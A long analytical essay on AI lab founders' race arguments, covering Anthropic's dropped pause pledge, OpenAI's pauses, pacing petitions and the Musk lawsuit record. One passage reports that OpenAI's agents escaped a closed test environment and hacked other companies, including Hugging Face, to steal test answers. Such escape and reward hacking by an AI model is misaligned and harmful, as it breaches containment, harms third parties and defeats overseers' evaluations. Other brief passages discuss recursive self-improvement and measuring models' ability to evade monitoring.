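The first version already had an exception for rivals. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions a great deal if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 broadened the exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because the extra risk it added would be small.

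The exceptions show that when Anthropic committed to pausing, it had already considered a careless rival as a reason not to. The argument it used in 2026 to drop the commitment was therefore at least two years old. But the kind of rival that justified not pausing had become much more ordinary, changing from a rogue state on the brink of destroying the world to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The 2024 reasoning is also close to the old excuse that Glover discussed in 1975, that the harm will happen anyway and one more contributor makes little difference.

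### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published a message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the money would enrich dictators and called this "a real downside", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that capital.

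By this time, Amodei had come to see authoritarian governments as the rival. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he had proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the lead in AI and keep the necessary chips from their adversaries. He still opposed putting large AI data centers in the Gulf, since an authoritarian government could use them to gain power over democracies. He thought a purely financial investment was different, though he conceded that the prospect of further investment would give investors some soft power.

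Amodei thought AI companies should all have refused to build in the Gulf. They had failed to agree on that, and he wrote that Anthropic was now at a disadvantage, which it had to make up in some less objectionable way. He really wished the company were not in that position.

The memo's timing and audience make it more credible as evidence of motive. Amodei wrote it before Anthropic took the money and addressed it to employees, many of whom would have preferred not to hear it. He named the downsides and predicted that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy. His fear of falling behind was probably genuine.

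It is less clear what he was afraid of losing. He assumes that Anthropic must stay at the frontier and considers only what this requires. A founder who feared authoritarian AI would at least want to compare a world in which Anthropic is somewhat smaller with one in which Gulf rulers own part of it. He spends more of the memo explaining why the money is tolerable. Sykes and Matza would have recognized this form of argument, in which the writer accepts a rule, regrets making an exception, and explains why circumstances forced him to, though the exception is not necessarily wrong. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was among the investors Anthropic announced that September.

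### The "calculated bet"

The race argument appears in full in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledges that it is developing a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

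All three premises are present. Anthropic also admits that it could be wrong by calling its decision to build AI a bet, which neither Altman nor Musk did in 2015. It concedes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be more cautious and under less commercial pressure.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argued strongly for the first premise, that abstaining would not prevent powerful AI. He wrote that the recipe is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast," and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. This makes the third premise, that taking part improves the outcome, harder to defend. If others would be nearly as fast without Anthropic, then its presence has very little effect on when powerful AI arrives, and the case for the company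 depends entirely on how much it changes the behavior of everyone else.

Amodei's answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that when one company sets a good example, others feel pressure to copy it. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. Competitive pressure can also lead companies to lower their standards, as it did in February.

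On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The new policy says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

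Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the clearest case in its record of the race argument deciding something, or at least of the company saying that it did. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but binding ones had not come, which strengthened the argument. The withdrawal also suited the company. The promise would not restrict Anthropic until its models became dangerous enough to trigger a pause, and they were getting closer to that point. Something similar had happened to OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause in 2019, when keeping it might have meant losing Microsoft's money.

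The cynical view does not fit well with Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department that same week. The department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to blacklist it as a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic could have argued that it should stay involved because a less careful company would otherwise take the work, but it did not. Evidently the company did not use "someone else will do it" as an excuse whenever a principle was hard to keep, though losing a government customer threatened its place at the frontier far less than halting its research would have.

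### What Anthropic told the stock market

In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and Fortune put its value at $965 billion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that days later, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Critics called this "doom marketing", a way of advertising a product by calling it dangerous.

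Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on October 26. On the cover, Anthropic describes its public purpose in nearly the same words as in the later certificates of incorporation and does not mention competitors. In the risk factors section, it warns prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

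A warning of that kind is poor evidence that a company is afraid, because lawyers write risk factors so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned. A company that did not believe in the danger might still include the warning, particularly if its chief executive had talked about the danger publicly for years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many of them think people are most likely to lose control of AI at that point. By his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also says that it will not slow frontier AI development alone, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for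 safety.

In the filing, as Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic argues that it must close the loop because others will otherwise take its business, which is what Kevin Scott feared for Microsoft in 2019. This argument leaves out the moral reason Anthropic gives in the constitution for staying ahead, which is that others are less careful. The founders may well believe both reasons. The emphasis differs partly because the filing is for investors, who have a right to know how the company will make money and less interest in who ought to win. On its website for the sale, Anthropic quotes a passage from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases.

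The filing also shows how much control the founders kept. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic has explained that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest against profit but don't have to answer to the public for it, and that the trust was meant to give them a reason to do so. On most other matters, the seven founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk that kind of majority at OpenAI in 2017. Dividing control between seven people and a trust is a good deal safer than giving it to one man, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders think that the outcome depends on who is in charge, and they have apparently decided that it should be them. That decision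 is consistent with both the race argument and ambition.

### A plan kept quiet, or a reason that grew

The documents allow two readings. In the first, the founders left OpenAI because they thought a careless company was about to lead the field, planned from the start to compete with it, and said so only once they were strong enough for it to matter. The 2021 certificate committed them to building advanced AI. Amodei already distrusted Altman, and he had known since 2011 of the idea of helping the right people build it first. The founders also had good reasons to keep quiet, since people who fear starting a race are unlikely to begin by announcing one.

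On the second reading, the founders wanted a laboratory where they could do research their own way, and their race argument expanded as the laboratory grew. At the start, they told OpenAI to expect less product work from them. They then held back a chatbot in 2022, told the public in 2023 that they needed to be near the frontier, and passed the frontier in 2024. Each later version of the argument permitted something an earlier version had discouraged, at about the time Anthropic wanted to do it.

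We would expect that pattern if Anthropic's ambition came first and its reason came later, but the release of ChatGPT also explains much of it. A company that stays quiet to avoid starting a race no longer has that reason once a rival has started one. Anthropic made its largest change of course within months of the release, and in the direction its stated fear implied. The release does not explain why the change was so large, because a laboratory has to stay close to the frontier to study dangerous models but does not obviously have to lead.

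The most likely account combines parts of both. The founders probably believed early on that careful people should work on the most powerful models, since nearly everything they did in 2021 and 2022 fits that belief. No documents from the time of the founding support the stronger claim, that a careful company has to win or at least must never stop alone. That claim was in a pitch to investors by 2023 and was company policy by 2026. The weaker belief can explain why Anthropic exists, but not why it has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

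### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a version of the second reading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first." They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

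The signatories agree on little else. They include founders of PauseAI, which wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's laboratory xAI, which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, whose members' books Anthropic had pirated.

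Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the center's three specific charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports this.
- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is correct, though the signatories' word "quietly" is unfair to a company that published the new policy and sent a founder to explain it to Time.
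- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In 2024 Anthropic did ask for large changes to SB 1047, a California bill that the center's political arm had co-sponsored. After lawmakers made some of them, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder successor.

Anthropic had already argued in February that a careful company that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace. The signatories do not say what a careful company should do if that is true, and instead criticize Anthropic's character. Constantin quotes Hendrycks warning against a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Sykes and Matza would have called this an appeal to a higher loyalty, and like them Hendrycks allows that the person making it may be sincere. But his evidence comes almost entirely from 2026, so it bears on how the race argument serves Anthropic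 now and hardly at all on whether the founders believed it in 2020.

The share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that eleven days later Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Like the 2022 decision, the pause could make the company lose customers, and this time the founders know what a head start is worth to a competitor. It also has the same limit, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, which is the part of the business that Anthropic's critics fear most.

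## 2023 to 2026: new laboratories and proposals to slow down

On March 9, 2023, Musk incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada. In an open letter dated March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had helped to fund, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk was one of the first to sign the letter, which described an "out-of-control race". It called for a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some people on the list denied having signed; Musk stood by his signature.

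A founder who races unwillingly should welcome a credible way to stop, so how founders respond to such proposals is evidence of their motives. This evidence doesn't depend on a court releasing their letters.

### A pause letter and a new laboratory

The pause would have barely slowed Musk. His company, soon known as xAI, had no model to stop training. It released its first chatbot, Grok, that November, and by its own account the model behind Grok was weaker than GPT-4. Musk could have complied with the letter and still built his laboratory at full speed while OpenAI paused training.

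In April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and that he would start a "third option" beside OpenAI and Google, though he was starting late. He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of it. When xAI launched in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. These statements contain all three premises of the race argument: AI is coming anyway, the others are building it badly, and his would be better.

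Musk incorporated the company before the letter came out, and The Information had reported in February that he was recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI. His explanation suggests a different order, in which people rejected a pause and he then started a laboratory. He may have decided much earlier that nobody would stop. Later in 2023 he wrote that he had known the letter would be futile and had wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. That makes his account consistent, but it also makes his signature poor evidence that he would have stopped, because he signed expecting others to refuse.

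Registering a company costs little, so the March date alone shows only that Musk wanted the option. The recruiting is better evidence that he had decided to go ahead. Some evidence also suggests he was still afraid. In February, Altman complained to him by text message about his public attacks on OpenAI. Musk apologized for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake." Altman had nothing to give him, so Musk had little apparent reason to feign the fear. But Musk was about to compete with Altman, and someone in that position can easily come to believe the worst of the other side.

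xAI began as a benefit corporation, but CNBC later found that it had given up this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

### A laboratory with no rival in its founding statement

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. On June 19 he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. In their founding statement they promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). They planned to sell nothing until they had built it. They wrote that their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would stay out of the "competitive rat race".

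The founders of Safe Superintelligence named no rival and did not call anyone careless. They justified building it by calling the problem the most important technical problem of our time. Hassabis had started DeepMind in 2010 for similar reasons, with no competitor in mind. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months, so a founder evidently does not need the race argument to start or fund a laboratory.

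Founders' public statements are a poor guide to what they say in private, as OpenAI's launch in 2015 showed. But Sutskever's plan fits badly with a fear of losing, because a founder who thought he had to outspend a careless company would want customers. Only his promise to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead is puzzling. Without a rival, it is not obvious why anyone should hurry, except that he wanted to see the technology built.

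Sutskever's conduct since then has been mixed. In 2025 he turned down Meta's attempt to buy the laboratory, although Gross left for Meta. Google's parent company invested in the laboratory and Google supplied it with chips, although Sutskever had given up a fortune at Google ten years earlier to help start a competing laboratory.

In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was pleasant not to worry about daily competition in the market. He gave two reasons the plan might change, neither of which involved a rival: superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it was. He also predicted that companies that competed fiercely would start to work together on safety once AI became visibly powerful.

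### How the laboratory heads answered in 2023

A month before the pause letter, OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models. The signatories quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now."

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Altman said in April that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that was true, a six-month pause would have changed little for OpenAI. The proposal also applied to everyone, which is the condition that laboratory heads usually set for slowing down. But it included no way to check that Google or a Chinese laboratory had really stopped. Altman could reasonably have refused for that reason, but it was not the objection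 he emphasized.

Three years later, Amodei gave a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is serious, and it agrees with what Anthropic wrote in March 2023 about needing large models for safety research. But an AI developer can also use it for years to reject a pause, because it implies that pausing is pointless until dangerous models exist.

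No laboratory paused because of the letter. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any action. The same month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. They suggested that the leading projects might agree, with the backing of a new international body, to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they justified building superintelligence despite the risks by pointing to the good it could do. They also thought stopping it would be difficult and risky.

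The Future of Life Institute issued another, stricter proposal in October 2025. Its text, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people soon signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not. Fear of rivals cannot fully explain why, because a general prohibition would have bound those rivals too, though the laboratory heads may have doubted that anyone could enforce it in China.

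### The petition of July 2026

On Saturday, July 11, 2026, protesters marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. They wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a pause if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he joined because the demand was so elegant. It is appealing because no laboratory would have to stop alone, so a head who refused would lose the usual excuse and have to give another reason for racing.

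Ten days later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2, including Sutskever. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

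The petition asked for much less than the marchers had. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces the text, in which the signatories said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

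The companies' leaders had little to lose by signing. Junior staff may have had more to lose, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. But Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so the OpenAI employees who signed were hardly defying their employer. Some of them went further than the petition. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Altman had made the same comparison in 2015 when he proposed creating OpenAI.

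### Offers that depend on everyone else

A sceptic could argue that offering to stop if every rival does too costs a company far less than stopping. If stopping would cost $50 billion and the chance that every rival agrees is 1 percent, the offer costs $500 million on average, and most likely nothing. The company gets credit for it immediately. Someone with no intention of stopping might well make the same offer, so it is weak evidence of reluctance to race.

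A laboratory can leave the race on its own. The usual reply, that no laboratory can stop the race alone, is true but does not show that leaving would be wrong. To show that, a founder has to add that the outcome is better with his company in the race than without it. This is the third premise of the race argument and the one with the least evidence behind it. People will find conditional offers entirely reasonable if they accept this premise, but not reassuring if they doubt it.

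Axios calls the laboratories' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on what their leaders want. Suppose that two laboratories can each race or pause. Each scores 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A laboratory that pauses alone scores 0, which leaves only the score for racing alone unspecified.

- If it is 4, because winning is worth more than a safer world, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise to pause if the other pauses is then worthless unless somebody can punish a cheat.
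- If it is 2, because the leader would honestly rather that nobody built the technology yet, racing pays only for a laboratory that expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Founders who say they race unwillingly are claiming to be in an assurance game, in which each lab would prefer to stop if the others did. They would need proof that the others had stopped, but little threat of punishment. If the claim is true, they should be eager for inspections and willing to be inspected first.

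Amodei's plan of September 2026 partly passes this test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever other companies did, and has since begun working with some. This exposes the company to embarrassment and reduces its secrecy, but does not by itself slow AI development. The agreement between companies depends on others and on governments, partly because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his account Anthropic would not lose ground to competitors in the part of the plan that slows AI down.

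Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leader who persuades everyone to slow down keeps the lead. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk both welcomed the plan. A sceptic can call their support selfish too, since companies that are behind also gain if the leader slows down. But if selfishness can explain support from both the leader and the companies behind it, support is not much evidence of motive, and the sceptic needs to look at what each company gives up.

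Amodei himself made it harder to claim that founders race unwillingly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A founder who thinks a pause is undesirable, and not just infeasible, would continue even if everyone else offered to stop. Amodei gave three reasons for continuing, of which only the first involves a rival: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be made safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe in safe AI.

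Amodei also wrote that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He recalled entering the field in 2014 for the sake of medicine and worrying about the risks afterward, so in his retrospective account the wish to build came before the fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

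### OpenAI stops, for a while

OpenAI has paused some of its work without waiting for anyone else. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that it had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". These may have been separate pauses, or one pause that people dated differently.

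This is stronger evidence than any petition, because OpenAI lost time while its competitors kept working. It also suggests that the pressure against slowing down unilaterally is weaker than the petition implied. There are two reasons for caution. First, Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the breach might have reached the level of danger at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Second, the company was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that are not training a new model can serve customers, so a company gives up less by pausing during such a shortage than at most other times. Still, the breach came first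 and is the more likely cause of the pause.

At a staff meeting reported in the same week, Altman discussed asking rival laboratories to join a voluntary pause. Two days later he wrote in a post that he agreed with Amodei on the need "to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). He accepted that pacing would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). He also said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

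### A limit without a number

In late November Pachocki proposed using perplexity to measure each laboratory's progress, so that all of them could observe the same limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported the plan in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, when it learns from huge amounts of writing. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as somebody choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

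Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

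It is hard to say what OpenAI would give up under this proposal. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit. They argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since most agreements are vague at first. But Altman and Brockman had already suggested in 2023 that the growth of AI capabilities be limited, and three and a half years later they still had not proposed a figure.

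OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is racing against its will. The post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The second point is close to what Musk and Altman thought in 2015, when they wanted a counterweight to Google. Someone who believes it has a reason to want several leading laboratories, and will not see their rivalry simply as a trap.

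One part of the plan did put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Pachocki published the company's own perplexity figures before any other laboratory had promised to do the same, and he acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Anthropic answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a bad limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his three objections. First, loss does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they practice tasks and get feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's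 index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on the first stage alone would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions.

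Kaplan's objections could have come from a competitor who wanted to kill the proposal, since finding fault with a measure is a respectable way to delay an agreement, but his remedy would make the limits harder to escape. He wants laboratories to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last bears on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says is starting at Anthropic and other companies, so a strict limit on it could slow Anthropic's own work. Kaplan supports measuring it, which would burden the company much less than a limit would.

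Exchanging figures may do some good even if no limit follows. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams that each know only their own capability can be more likely to cause a disaster than two teams that also know each other's.

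## 2024 to 2026: how the lawsuit shaped the record, and what the founders said under oath

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman on February 29, 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. He accused them of violating OpenAI's founding mission by putting profit ahead of benefiting humanity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024). The next day the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted online that "the discovery will be epic", and Musk replied, "Yes." Chan, Beaty and O'Brien (2024), who reported the exchange, expected OpenAI's lawyers to fight to keep some documents confidential, but OpenAI was the first to publish a selection of the founders' emails.

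### Who chose the letters

On March 5, OpenAI (2024) posted a reply signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders. They quoted from four email exchanges to argue that Musk had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company, had tried to control it, and had never expected it to give away all its science.

The founders shortened two of the quotations in ways that matter for the race argument. They quoted Musk's 2015 advice to announce a bigger budget "to avoid sounding hopeless", but cut the rest of the phrase, which compared the budget with Google's and Facebook's spending. They also ended Sutskever's 2016 remark about not sharing the science just before he admitted that sharing helped recruitment. OpenAI printed the fuller emails at the foot of the post, so it was not hiding the omitted words, which had no bearing on its dispute with Musk.

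A week later, OpenAI's lawyers warned that discovery would show Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI "to be controlled by Musk himself", as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk dropped the state case in June and sued again in federal court in August.

Musk's lawyers released his side's first large collection of emails, including Altman's May 2015 email about Google, with a longer complaint filed on November 14, 2024. In the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), they described the early OpenAI as an "independent charity committed to safety and transparency", so they wanted emails in which the founders sounded like people starting a charity. *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (Blumberg and Burnson, 2024) reports that the lawyers also accused OpenAI of sacrificing safety in a race to get ahead. Yet Musk himself had been urging OpenAI's staff to hurry since 2016.

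OpenAI answered on December 13 with a second selection of documents, mostly from 2017, to prove that Musk had demanded a for-profit company and had registered one. It included Sutskever's messages about computers to explain why it needed such a company. Those messages are among the best evidence of how the founders measured themselves against Google. In the same post, OpenAI cited national competition as an argument against the lawsuit, writing that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI."

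Musk had no written contract, so lawyers on both sides had to look for promises in old emails, texts and private notes. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without one. His lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

Much more became public in January 2026, while lawyers argued over whether the case should go to trial. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) drew on thousands of pages of unsealed evidence. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reported on Brockman's diary and his sworn answers about it, which came out in the same weeks. Musk's lawyers had picked the diary entries that made his co-founders look deceitful. On January 16, the day after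 the judge sent the case to trial, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer extracts. One of these also has an ellipsis in the middle.

The trial exhibits followed, starting in late April. Musk's lawyers used them to show that the founders had promised a charity, while OpenAI's lawyers used them to show that Musk had wanted control and had known about the for-profit plans. Field's list for the first two days of releases has 44 items, with exhibit numbers as high as 1,444. The lawyers had probably marked many more documents than they had shown by then, though exhibit numbers can skip.

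Musk was testifying that week, and every email and text on that list appears to come from a conversation that included him. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's founders is therefore what they said to Musk, a donor who was known to fear Google. Brockman's diary and his texts with Sutskever are valuable partly because neither man was writing to Musk.

### A question outside the case

The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run a charity. In its October 2025 motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) listed the issues for the judge, including whether Musk had the right to sue, whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had misled him, whether he had been justified in relying on what he was told, and whether he had sued too late. A court could decide all of these without knowing why the founders wanted to build AGI.

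In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, who explained that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course. They can get around this rule by proving that somebody lied to them at the time of the gift. So lawyers preparing such a case search for statements about corporate structure and come across remarks about DeepMind only by accident.

Both sides also benefited from agreeing that the founders had feared Google. It let Musk say he had given his money to protect humanity, and it helped OpenAI explain the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Neither side therefore had a reason to use the trial to test whether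 fear of Google had really motivated the founders in 2015 or was only a good way to win support.

In her January 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces, the judge accordingly listed among the undisputed facts that "after months of discussion" the founders concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. But those four words come from Altman's email of May 25, 2015, the earliest letter in the published correspondence about the laboratory. Altman proposed the idea at the start, and the judge described it as a conclusion that the group reached later. Nothing in the case depended on this difference, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether the idea or the discussions came first.

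Her summary also leans toward Musk, as the law required. A judge deciding whether to end a case before trial must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side that wants to continue. She wrote, for example, that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of the call, as OpenAI published them, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". He wanted to keep a charitable purpose while changing to a kind of company that can have shareholders, but the shorter quotation makes him sound like a defender of the nonprofit.

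### What is missing

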